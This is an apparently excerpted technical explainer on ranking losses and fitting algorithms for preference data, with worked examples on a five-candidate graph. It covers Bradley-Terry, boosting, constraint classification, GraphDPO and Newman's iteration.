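The bounds are loose, mainly because candidate 2 scores 3 points above candidate 5, even though candidate 5 beats it. Dividing all five scores by 5 doesn't change the order, so the disagreement error stays at 3/8, but the surrogate loss falls from 1.32 to 0.95. The surrogate penalises confident mistakes more than narrow ones, whereas the error depends only on the order. A lower surrogate loss doesn't always mean a better order. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) proved in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that convex losses made of separate terms for each pair can favour the wrong order even with unlimited data.

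### Bradley-Terry and softmax as special cases

If each part is a single arrow, the surrogate is the Bradley-Terry loss. Since 1/σ(t) equals 1 + e⁻ᵗ,

$$\log_2\big(1 + e^{\,f(x,y^-) - f(x,y^+)}\big) = -\log_2 \sigma\big(f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)\big)$$

Changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies the loss by a constant. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, write the training loss in the form on the left, with natural logarithms. According to *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), this loss is widely used in learning to rank, often without mention of the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers can justify the loss without the model because it is also an upper bound on the number of wrong arrows, but they need the model to interpret a difference in scores as the log-odds of a preference.

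Now suppose that an example has one correct label y and that a single part contains its arrows to all the rivals. Writing the 1 as e⁰ and taking out the factor 1/e^{f(x,y)} gives

$$\log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{\,f(x,y') - f(x,y)}\Big) = -\log_2 \frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x,y')}}$$

where the last sum runs over all the labels, including y. This is *softmax cross-entropy*, the standard loss for training classifiers. The same k − 1 arrows therefore give either the Bradley-Terry loss or the softmax loss, depending only on whether the developer counts them separately or together.

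The decomposition affects which mistakes the training concentrates on. Candidate 5 beats 2 and 4 in the five-candidate graph, but the scores contradict both preferences. The gradient of the loss gives each arrow a weight, its own term divided by 1 plus the sum of the terms in its part:

| Arrow | Term | Weight as a separate part | Weight in candidate 5's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5→2 | 20.09 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
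| 5→4 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Both arrows strongly affect the scores when they are separate parts, but when they share a part, the larger violation gets nearly all the weight. This weighting matches the domination error, since fixing 5→4 alone would leave candidate 5's part wrong. The weights within a part add up to less than 1, however many arrows it has.

For a full ranking, the domination loss is the negative log-likelihood of the ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. Each candidate's part contains that candidate and everything below it, and contributes the negative log-probability of choosing the top candidate under a softmax over the part. The dominated loss corresponds to building the ranking from the bottom, by choosing the worst remaining candidate each time. For three or more candidates these are different models, so the two losses generally give different scores even for full rankings.

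Partial preferences generally break this correspondence, because the parts may overlap in ways that no step-by-step choice would produce. The loss is then no longer the likelihood of the data, though it still bounds the error.

### Fitting the scores by boosting

Dekel and colleagues minimise the surrogate with *boosting*, a family of methods that combine many simple functions into one accurate one. The simple functions here are *base ranking functions* h₁ to hₙ, each of which gives every candidate a crude score, and the model is their weighted sum:

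$$f(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j\, h_j(x,y)$$

The algorithm has to find the weights λ. Before it starts, it calculates how strongly each base function opposes each arrow e, as the score the function gives the worse candidate minus the score it gives the better one:

$$\pi_{e,j} = h_j(x,y^-) - h_j(x,y^+)$$

For each arrow, it also sums the absolute values of π over all the base functions. It sets ρ to the largest of these sums, and ρ limits the size of the steps. All the weights λ start at zero.

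Each round then has three steps. First, the algorithm gives every arrow the weight q_e described above, which is the arrow's term divided by 1 plus the sum of the terms in its part. If an arrow belongs to several parts, the algorithm adds its weights from each, but in the four decompositions here every arrow belongs to exactly one part.

Next, it totals the evidence against and for each base function:

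$$W_j^+ = \sum_{e:\ \pi_{e,j} > 0} \frac{q_e\, \pi_{e,j}}{s}, \qquad W_j^- = \sum_{e:\ \pi_{e,j} < 0} \frac{q_e\, |\pi_{e,j}|}{s}$$

The sums run over all arrows in the training data, and s is the number of parts in the arrow's example. W⁺ measures how much the function favours the worse candidates, and W⁻ measures how much it favours the better ones. Both give more weight to poorly satisfied arrows.

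Finally, it updates all the weights at once:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j - \frac{1}{2\rho} \ln \frac{W_j^+}{W_j^-}$$

A function with more evidence for it than against it gains weight, and a function with more evidence against it loses weight.

The five-candidate graph shows one round of this. Each candidate has its own base function, equal to 1 for that candidate and 0 for the others, so each λ is a candidate's score. Every arrow involves two candidates, so ρ is 2. When each part is a single arrow and all scores are zero, every arrow has weight one half. The update then gives each candidate a score of ¼ ln(wins/losses), which is 0.27 for candidate 1, −0.17 for candidate 2, 0.17 for candidate 3 and 0 for candidate 5.

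Candidate 4 has two losses and no wins, so its W⁻ is zero and its score goes to minus infinity. The new order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which contradicts two arrows, 2→3 and 3→1.

Dekel and colleagues prove that each round lowers the loss, measured in natural logarithms, by at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sqrt{W_j^+} - \sqrt{W_j^-}\Big)^2$$

In the example, this guarantees a fall of at least 0.09 from the starting loss of 0.69. The actual fall is 0.20.

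The proof first uses the inequality −log(1 − a) ≥ a to show that a part's loss falls by at least the weighted sum, over the part's arrows, of 1 minus the factor by which each arrow's term changes. Dividing the step by ρ ensures that the base functions' combined effect on any arrow is like a weighted average, with weights that total at most 1. Because 1 − eᶻ is concave, the bound then splits into a separate piece for each base function, and the algorithm uses the step size that maximizes each piece.

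A falling loss that can't go below zero must converge to some value, but that value isn't necessarily the minimum. The guaranteed fall is zero only when W⁺ equals W⁻ for every base function. The gradient is then zero too, and because the loss is convex, any such point is a global minimum. To conclude that the weights also converge, Dekel and colleagues further require that the weights stay within a closed, bounded region and that the minimum be unique.

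The five-candidate example fails both conditions. Candidate 4's score has no lower limit, and adding a constant to all five scores leaves the loss unchanged. Dekel and colleagues note that adding a penalty that keeps the weights moderate, a form of regularisation, enforces both.

The guarantee slows training because ρ depends on the most extreme arrow in the training data. In the news experiment below, a base function equals 1 when a given word occurs once in the article, and an arrow between two categories involves two base functions for each word. A single article with 100 of the selected words would make ρ at least 200 and shrink every step for every article accordingly.

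### The Reuters experiment

To compare the four errors, Dekel and colleagues trained models on about 66,000 Reuters articles from January 1997, with 103 categories. They used the three layers described earlier: correct categories, their siblings and all the others. Graphs in the test data had an average of 820 arrows.

They selected about 3,200 informative words and made a base function for each combination of a word and a category, about 330,000 in all. If the word occurs in the article, the function equals 1 plus the logarithm of the word's count for its own category, and zero for every other category. If the word does not occur, the function is zero for all categories.

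They ran the algorithm once for each decomposition and measured all four errors for each resulting model on articles left out of its training. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The table shows the average test errors, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Trained on | Zero-one error | Disagreement error | Domination error | Dominated error |
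|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.63 | 0.068 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Disagreement | 0.73 | 0.063 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Domination | **0.59** | **0.049** | **0.35** | **0.10** |
| Dominated | **0.59** | 0.067 | 0.41 | **0.10** |

Training on the domination error gave the best result, or tied for it, on every measure. The most surprising comparison is with the disagreement error, which was the usual choice for sorting text into categories at the time. The disagreement error counts wrong arrows, yet the model trained on it got 6.3% of arrows wrong, while the model trained on the domination error got 4.9% wrong. In a graph with 820 arrows, that is about 52 wrong arrows compared with about 40.

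Dekel and colleagues don't test why this happened. The domination error probably doesn't give the correct categories more weight than counting arrows does. For example, an article with 2 correct categories, 6 siblings and 95 others has 772 arrows. The correct categories are the better side of 202 of them (12 to siblings and 190 to the others), or 26%. They account for 2 of the 8 parts in the domination error, or 25%.

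A more likely reason is how the loss distributes weight within a part. Most categories are obviously wrong for a given article, so when the loss counts single arrows, hundreds of easy comparisons can outweigh the few difficult ones. The domination loss gives most of a part's weight to the worse categories that come closest to the better one or outrank it. This weighting seems to have helped the model on new articles, even when errors are counted by single arrows.

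All this evidence comes from one collection of news articles and one type of linear model. The published table has no standard errors, which matters most for small differences, such as 0.10 against 0.12 on the dominated error. With 66,000 articles, the large gaps between the domination and disagreement rows are less likely to be due to chance.

The experiment also leaves out contradictory preferences, which the framework is unusual in allowing. A layered graph has no cycles, because every arrow points from a higher layer to a lower one. The results therefore don't show which decomposition works best on such preferences.

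### The domination loss in language models

More than twenty years later, *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a loss of the same form to train language models. Its method, GraphDPO, extends *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. To score a response, GraphDPO takes its log-probability under the model being trained, subtracts its log-probability under a fixed reference model, and multiplies the difference by a constant.

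For each prompt, the language model writes several responses, and a program sorts them into layers. In one example, two of eight computer programs pass every test, three pass 60% and three pass none. This makes 21 arrows but only five parts, one for each program that beats at least one other. Responses in the same layer have no arrow between them, so the loss never pushes two equally good responses apart. Programs in the same layer also beat the same programs, so the computer can add up the exponentials for each layer once and reuse the totals. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of arrows can grow with its square.

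Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS), using eight responses per prompt. PRO, one of the methods they compared, fits the Plackett-Luce model to a strict ranking and puts tied responses in an arbitrary order.

| Method | Preferences used | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The best response over the worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
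| PRO | A strict ranking of all eight | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| GraphDPO | Each response over all lower layers | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

GraphDPO also beat the strongest other method on each test, by 1.1, 2.0 and 4.0 points without reference solutions. Adding a known correct solution to the graph raised the scores by a further 0.3 to 1.5 points.

The results are consistent with the Reuters findings but don't address the same question. DPO used only two of the eight responses, so its lower accuracy may come from having less data. PRO used all eight but was handicapped by having to learn from an arbitrary order among equal responses. A direct comparison of domination with disagreement would require a model trained on every arrow of the graph as a separate part, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

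On the two mathematics tests, every answer was either correct or incorrect, so the graphs had at most two layers. Even for programming, only 17.8% of prompts gave three or more layers when the untrained model wrote the responses. Liu and colleagues did not test noisy human preferences or graphs without layers.

### Which error suits which use

The domination error suits tasks with reliable labels where a good candidate has to beat every bad one, such as *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one to show. Malik and colleagues use this kind of count for five of the six subject areas in RewardBench 2. Each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest.

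Requiring the correct response to rank above all three incorrect ones is stricter than counting pairs. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single pair. A reward model that orders 90% of the pairs correctly may rank the correct response first for 90% of prompts if its mistakes all fall on the same prompts, or for as few as 70% if each mistake falls on a different prompt. The disagreement error is the same in both cases, but users would see a wrong answer three times as often in the second.

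The main argument for counting errors on single arrows is noise. People's repeated judgments, as estimated earlier, imply that about one answer in five is wrong. If the mistakes are independent, a part with four arrows has a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of containing none. A model that ranked every candidate perfectly would then be marked wrong on 59% of such parts, but on only 20% of single arrows. The domination loss would also tend to give the most weight to the mistaken arrows, since good scores contradict these most strongly. The disagreement error is therefore the safer default for separate human comparisons, even though it did poorly on Reuters, where the labels came from editors and the arrows from a tree.

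The dominated error is appropriate when the harm comes from bad candidates that rank too high. If a search engine must keep fraudulent pages below all legitimate ones, the dominated error counts each fraudulent page that ranks above at least one legitimate page. The domination error would instead count the legitimate pages ranked below a fraudulent one, so a single fraudulent page at the top would give the maximum error, and more fraudulent pages near the top would not increase it.

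The zero-one error makes sense for small graphs without cycles, when only a completely correct result is useful. RewardBench 2 uses it as part of the score for its sixth subject area, which has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one.

Malik and colleagues add a second requirement there, that the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The four errors can't measure this because they ignore pairs without an arrow. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would have no error, yet a language model trained with it would learn to answer "red" every time. *Efficient Learning of Label Ranking by Soft Projections onto Polyhedra* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2005) includes gap sizes in the decomposition. Its large-margin loss sets a minimum gap for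 each arrow and penalizes each part by its largest shortfall, but it also leaves equally good candidates unconstrained.

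## Choosing a fitting method

After choosing preference pairs and a way to count errors, developers need an algorithm to find the scores. Besides boosting, they can turn ranking into ordinary classification, fit scores with a penalty for each violated preference, train a separate classifier for every pair of candidates, or maximise the likelihood of the data. These methods differ in how much computation they need and how they handle conflicting preferences.

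### Turning preferences into classification

Constraint classification, the method of Har-Peled and colleagues, scores each label with a linear function of the input and turns each preference pair into a training example for a binary classifier. For example, if there are three labels and the input is a number t, described by the two features t and 1, then each label has two weights and the model is a row of six weights.

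If t is 2 and label 3 is correct, there are two preferences. For each one, the method copies the features (2, 1) into the better label's place in a row of six numbers, puts the negated features in the worse label's place, and fills the rest with zeros:

| Preference | Label 1's place | Label 2's place | Label 3's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over 1 | −2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 3 over 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 | 2, 1 |

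Multiplying each entry in a row by its weight and adding the results gives the better label's score minus the worse label's, so a preference holds exactly when the total is positive. The method treats each row as a positive example and a copy with all signs reversed as a negative one. Any algorithm that separates the two classes with a plane through the origin therefore finds scores that satisfy every preference. For example, the weights (−1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) give the labels scores of −t, 1 and t. The totals for the two rows are 4 and 1, so both preferences hold.

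With these scores, label 1 comes first when t is below −1, label 2 when t is between −1 and 1, and label 3 when t is above 1. One-versus-all, the common alternative at the time, trained a classifier for each label to separate it from all the others. It has trouble with label 2 here because no single threshold separates the middle of a line from both ends.

The simplest version of constraint classification, the perceptron, goes through the preferences one at a time. Whenever the better label doesn't score higher than the worse one, it adds the input's features to the better label's weights and subtracts them from the worse label's. If some set of weights satisfies every preference, the perceptron eventually finds one and stops.

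The perceptron never stops when preferences conflict. For the cycle 1→2→3→1 on a single input, the three rows add up to zero, so their totals can't all be positive. If the perceptron starts from zero weights and takes the arrows in order, it makes three corrections that cancel out, so every pass ends with the weights back at zero. Har-Peled and colleagues exclude cycles within an example by definition, but contradictions between examples cause the same problem.

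In experiments by Har-Peled and colleagues, constraint classification outperformed one-versus-all on six public datasets and on synthetic data that a linear model could fit perfectly. The two methods did not differ significantly in tagging words by part of speech, a task with about three million examples and 50 tags. They conjecture that language tasks of this kind don't need the more flexible method. Every example in the main comparison had one correct label, so the results show an advantage in classification but don't establish whether it extends to learning from partial or conflicting preferences.

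### Paying for broken preferences

Large-margin methods, which extend the support vector machine, allow the model to break a preference at a price. Each preference requires the better candidate to lead by at least 1, and a *slack variable* ξ measures any shortfall:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-) \ge 1 - \xi,\quad \xi \ge 0$$

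The first term keeps the weights w small, and C sets the penalty per unit of slack. Since slack can be as large as necessary, a solution exists even when the preferences form a cycle. The smallest slack that satisfies a pair's constraint is max(0, 1 − gap), known as the *hinge loss*.

Earlier methods gave every pair its own slack variable. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer also allow one slack variable for each part of the preference graph, which must be at least as large as the largest shortfall in that part. In the five-candidate graph, candidate 5, with its score of −2, misses the required lead over candidate 2 by 4 points and over candidate 4 by 2 points. Separate slack variables add a penalty of 6C, and a shared one adds 4C. Correcting only 5→4 reduces the penalty by 2C with separate slack variables but leaves it unchanged with a shared one, so a shared variable concentrates training on the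 worst violation, much as the domination loss does.

Around the cycle 1→2→3→1, the three score gaps add up to zero but the required leads add up to 3, so separate slack variables must total at least 3. Equal scores reach this minimum, and so do the scores 2, 1 and 0, which satisfy two of the three preferences. Since the hinge loss is the same for both, the penalty on large weights favours equal scores.

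The main obstacle to this approach is the amount of computation. Solvers often work with an equivalent "dual" problem that has one variable for each arrow, and a part with k candidates can have up to k²/4 arrows. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer require each part to consist of two groups, with every candidate in one preferred to every candidate in the other. The solution then depends only on the total adjustment to each candidate, so k variables are enough. For 100 candidates, this takes 100 variables instead of as many as 2,500.

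The *soft projection* algorithm takes one part at a time and balances the size of the change in the weights against the remaining error, which is weighted by C. It sorts the candidates by how far their scores are from their targets. It then finds the best total adjustment, which it adds across the better group and subtracts across the worse group, moving the candidates furthest off target the most. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time grows as k log k.

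Candidate 5 is preferred to candidates 2 and 4. Suppose the input's feature vector has length 1. If C is at least 2, the algorithm raises candidate 5 from −2 to 0 and lowers candidate 2 from 1 to −1. Candidate 4 stays at −1 because raising candidate 5 already gives it the required lead over candidate 4. If C is 1, candidates 5 and 2 move by only 1 point each, and candidate 5 still scores below candidate 2. A low C thus limits how far any one group of preferences can move the scores, which helps when some preferences are mistakes.

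To fit a whole dataset, the algorithm revisits the parts repeatedly, replacing each part's old adjustment with a new one. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer prove that this reaches the best solution if each step picks the part that offers the largest improvement. On synthetic problems with up to 100 labels and 1,000 examples, the algorithm took no more than four seconds. LOQO, a commercial general-purpose solver, could not solve the original form of the problem in reasonable time even with 20 labels, and it was still slower than the algorithm on the reduced form.

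These experiments measured only speed, so they don't show whether shared slack variables give better rankings. Stopping when progress slows is also risky, because in one run progress per step became tiny after about 1,000 steps, before the algorithm had converged.

### A classifier for every pair of labels

Ranking by pairwise comparison, the method of Hüllermeier and colleagues, trains a classifier for each pair of labels rather than learning a score for each label. For k labels, it trains k(k − 1)/2 classifiers, each on the examples that compare its two labels. Given a new input, each classifier estimates the probability that one label beats the other. The method adds up each label's probabilities of beating the others and sorts the labels by these totals.

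Conflicts between different pairs matter only when the method combines the classifiers' predictions, because each classifier is trained on a single pair. Suppose that, for some input, 40% of people rank three labels 1, 2, 3, another 40% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 20% rank them 3, 1, 2. Accurate classifiers would predict 1 over 2 with probability 0.6, 2 over 3 with 0.8, and 3 over 1 with 0.6, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Adding up each label's probabilities of being preferred to the other two gives 1.0 for label 1, 1.2 for label 2 and 0.8 for label 3. The resulting ranking is 2, 1, 3, even though most people prefer 1 to 2.

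Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that this voting rule minimises the expected squared error in the labels' positions if the probabilities are correct. A developer who wants to minimise a different error can change the voting rule and keep the classifiers.

Splitting the problem into separate classifiers also saves time. If a learning algorithm takes time proportional to nᵃ on n examples, and each example has d preferences, training the separate classifiers takes time of order d·nᵃ at most, while constraint classification takes (d·n)ᵃ. With ten preferences per example and a quadratic-time algorithm, this multiplies the training time by at most about 10 for separate classifiers and about 100 for constraint classification. A support vector machine version of constraint classification took almost five hours on a vowel-recognition dataset with 528 examples and more than seven days on a yeast dataset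 with 2,465.

The comparison covered ten datasets, all with full rankings. For five of them, Hüllermeier and colleagues generated the rankings from another classifier's probabilities. In the other five, the rankings order points in time by how active a yeast gene was. The table shows accuracy on new data, measured by Kendall's tau, and training time in seconds for four of the ten datasets. Constraint classification here uses a noise-tolerant perceptron, and boosting is the method of Dekel and colleagues.

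| Dataset | Pairwise: tau | Pairwise: time | Constraint: tau | Constraint: time | Boosting: tau | Boosting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 3 labels | 0.921 | 0.06 | 0.933 | 0.02 | 0.942 | 0.6 |
| Vowel, 11 labels | 0.647 | 0.9 | 0.623 | 12.5 | 0.601 | 36.1 |
| Yeast (dtt), 4 labels | 0.174 | 1.2 | 0.180 | 19.6 | 0.167 | 2.5 |
| Yeast (spo), 11 labels | 0.140 | 11.0 | 0.138 | 343.5 | 0.132 | 61.8 |

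Pairwise comparison has a clearer advantage in speed than in tau. It had the highest tau on six of the ten datasets, but most of its leads over the perceptron were small.

Partial preferences weaken the case for pairwise comparison. When Hüllermeier and colleagues randomly deleted labels from the training rankings, all three methods still performed well, but pairwise comparison was the most sensitive to the deletions and boosting the least. Deleting half the labels removes about three quarters of the pairs, which leaves a method with a separate model for every pair little data to train each one. A score-based method can use a comparison of labels 1 and 2 to improve its prediction for labels 1 and 3. The shortened rankings were still consistent, so the experiment did not test how the methods handle contradictions.

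For the 103 Reuters categories, the method would need 5,253 classifiers instead of 103 score functions. It can't rank a language model's responses at all in this form, because every prompt brings new responses and there is no fixed list of pairs to train on. (Neural networks that take any two responses and compare them directly avoid this problem.)

### Three votes against one

Suppose four people compare candidates A and B for the same input, and three choose A. No scores can agree with all four votes, so the gap between the fitted scores depends on the loss function.

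Under the log loss, each vote pushes the score gap between A and B in its own direction, with a force of 1 minus the probability that the model gives that vote. Suppose A gets three votes and B gets one, and let p be the modeled probability that A wins. The forces balance when 3(1 − p) = p, so the fitted p is 0.75, which equals A's share of the votes, and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The *exponential loss*, e^(−gap), which many boosting methods minimise, gives half that gap, because 3e^(−gap) = e^(gap) when the gap is ½ ln 3, or 0.55. Under the hinge loss, each vote contributes a gradient of constant size until its candidate leads by 1. The three votes for A outweigh the one for B until A leads by 1. Beyond that, only the vote for B contributes, so the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.

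| Loss | Gap at 3 to 1 | Gap at 2 to 1 | Gap at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.10 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2.30 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

With the hinge loss, the gap between two candidates' scores shows which one won the vote but not by how much. Squaring the hinge loss makes the gap reflect the margin as well. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) shows that for a family of losses including the log, exponential, squared and squared hinge losses, a loss close to its minimum guarantees a ranking error close to its minimum. The family doesn't include the ordinary hinge loss. When preferences compete, overriding a three-to-one vote still adds more to the ordinary hinge loss than overriding a two-to-one vote, but the resulting scores can't be converted into probabilities.

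The losses also differ in how much weight they give a vote that looks like a mistake. In the five-candidate graph, the arrow 5→2 contradicts a score gap of 3 points. It contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.95 under the log loss, 1 under the hinge loss and 20.09 under the exponential loss. The exponential loss is therefore a poor choice for noisy human preferences.

Scaling the log loss by the strength of each preference can reverse the result. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a rule with weights of 10 for "much better", 3 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". If the three people who chose A found it slightly better and the fourth found B much better, the weighted vote is 3 to 10. The gap becomes ln(3/10), or −1.20, and B ranks first. A developer may want this, but it lets one mistaken "much better" outvote several careful judgments.

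### Computing the most likely scores

For the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data. The general method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every score a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with one step after each game (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

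When the candidates are a fixed list and each has its own score, a simpler procedure needs no step size. It works with *strengths* π, where π = e^score, so that candidate i beats j with probability pᵢⱼ = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If wᵢⱼ is the number of votes for i over j, and nᵢⱼ is the total number of votes between the two, Zermelo's rule from the 1920s is

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}}$$

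The numerator is the candidate's number of wins, and the denominator is the number that the model predicts. The strengths stop changing when the two match for every candidate. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same condition into a different rule:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}$$

Both rules lead to the same scores if finite best scores exist. Newman found that his rule was faster on every dataset he tried, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends his rule to comparisons of more than two candidates and reports that the extended rule needs roughly 5 to 400 times fewer passes.

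The speed depends on a detail of the programming. A program can calculate all the new strengths from the old ones and replace them together, or it can update one candidate at a time and use each new value immediately. For the vote of three to one, Newman's rule reduces to π_A ← 3π_B and π_B ← π_A/3. The correct ratio of strengths is 3. Starting from equal strengths, the ratio develops as follows:

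| Rule and order of updates | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo, all together | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Zermelo, one at a time | 2.40 | 2.87 | 2.98 |
| Newman, all together | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Newman, one at a time | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Newman's rule gives the exact answer after one pass when the updates happen one at a time, but its estimate alternates between 9 and 1 forever when they happen simultaneously. Zermelo's rule does unusually well here because there are only two candidates.

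Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that this failure also occurs beyond toy examples. They calculate the factor by which each pass shrinks the remaining error once the strengths are close to the solution. The table gives this factor for simulated data with 500 candidates of widely varying strength, and the approximate number of passes needed to shrink the error a millionfold.

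| Which candidates people compare | Zermelo, one at a time | Newman, all together | Newman, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.849 (84) | 0.376 (14) | 0.149 (7) |
| Mostly pairs within two clusters | 0.910 (146) | 0.837 (78) | 0.707 (40) |
| Mostly pairs across two groups | 0.836 (77) | 0.829 (74) | 0.128 (7) |

Updating candidates one at a time matters most when nearly all comparisons are between two groups, as when students answer test questions and each answer counts as a win for the student or the question. If all comparisons are between the groups, the factor for updating together is 1, so progress isn't guaranteed. In one experiment with comparisons of this kind, Newman's rule with one-at-a-time updates was about 17 times as fast as Zermelo's when the program updated one group and then the other, and about 7 times as fast when it updated candidates in random order.

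Cyclic preferences can keep Newman's rule from converging if all the strengths are updated together. When Han and colleagues arranged 20 candidates in a ring, with each one beating only the next, these updates moved the strengths away from the solution. Updating one strength at a time still converged, and did so faster than Zermelo's rule. Newman had already proved that one-at-a-time updates never lower the likelihood. Han and colleagues also compared his rule with a family of rules that includes Zermelo's. Newman's was the fastest in most of their tests, but they prove that it is the fastest only for a special case of two-group comparisons.

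Switching from Zermelo's rule to gradient descent does not fix slow convergence. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, 2019) shows that the two methods converge at essentially the same rate, which depends on how well the comparisons connect the candidates. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the likelihood, is typically the fastest when there are few candidates. But its time per step grows with the cube of the number of candidates, while a pass of Newman's rule takes time proportional only to the number of comparisons.

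These rules suit a list of chess players, or of language models that users compare, but not a reward model, which has to score responses outside its training data. A reward model uses one neural network to produce all the scores, and developers usually train it by gradient descent on the log loss, using small batches of pairs.

The balance of three votes against one holds only if the network treats all four votes as judgments of the same comparison. If they concern similar pairs of responses to four different prompts, a large enough network can fit the dissenting vote separately, with a score gap in the opposite direction. Longer training will widen that gap whether the vote was a real exception or a mistake.

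## Checking what the comparisons can determine

The algorithms in the previous section find the best scores only if finite best scores exist. In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford showed that, for the Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each candidate, they exist exactly when the preference graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any candidate to any other. Equivalently, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, however one divides the candidates into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. The best scores are then unique up to a constant added to all of them. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), the condition doesn't depend on how one fixes that constant.

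If nobody has compared the members of one group with those of another, any gap between the two groups fits the data equally well. If people have compared them and one group won every time, the likelihood keeps rising as that group's scores increase, so the best gap is infinite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort every pair of candidates by the arrows between them, including indirect chains:

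| Chains of arrows between i and j | Fitted probability that i beats j |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Only from i to j | 1 |
| In neither direction | Any value fits equally well |

Consistent preferences fail Ford's condition. If people compare five candidates in all ten pairs and every answer agrees with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, no arrow leads from a lower-ranked candidate to a higher-ranked one. Doubling any scores that satisfy every preference lowers the log loss, so no set of scores is best. With three candidates and one comparison per pair, finite best scores exist only if the answers form a cycle. Some answers must therefore conflict for the comparisons to determine how far apart the candidates are, and not only their order.

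A program will usually return finite numbers anyway, because it stops after a certain number of steps. Under gradient descent, a gap that should be infinite grows by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in the number of steps, so its size depends mostly on when training stopped. Butler and Whelan point out that a fitting procedure usually reaches its iteration limit because some of the estimates don't exist.

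### Fitting the five-candidate graph

The five-candidate graph isn't strongly connected, because candidate 4 never wins. Its score falls without limit, as it did in the first round of boosting. A single win for candidate 4 over any other candidate would make all five scores finite.

The other four candidates are strongly connected. People compared every pair among them once. Candidates 1 and 3 won two of these comparisons each, and candidates 2 and 5 won one each. Candidates 1 and 5 also beat candidate 4, but those wins don't affect the four scores because the fitted probability of each win is 1. In a complete round robin, the Bradley-Terry order matches the order by number of wins, so 1 and 3 tie for first place and 2 and 5 tie behind them.

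The best scores make each candidate's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Let p be the probability that a candidate in the upper tie beats one in the lower tie. Candidate 1 faces 2 and 5, which it beats with probability p, and 3, which it beats with probability one half:

$$p + p + \tfrac12 = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac34$$

The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Candidate 2's probability of winning is ¼ against candidate 1, ¼ against candidate 3 and ½ against candidate 5. These sum to 1, which matches its one win.

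The fit gives a probability of 1 that candidate 2 beats candidate 4, although nobody compared them and the indirect evidence is weak. It also ties candidate 3 with candidate 1 and candidate 5 with candidate 2, although some rankings satisfy both 3→1 and 5→2.

### What a penalty changes

A common remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large scores to the loss:

$$L(f) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2$$

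The sum runs over the candidates' scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the best scores finite for any graph and removes the free constant, since they now add up to zero. It is equivalent to assuming beforehand that scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1/λ. The table shows its effect on the five-candidate graph. In the first row, the four finite scores add up to zero.

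| λ | Candidate 1 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 5 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 4 | Probability that 2 beats 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −∞ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.32 | 0.29 | −3.35 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −1.85 | 0.86 |
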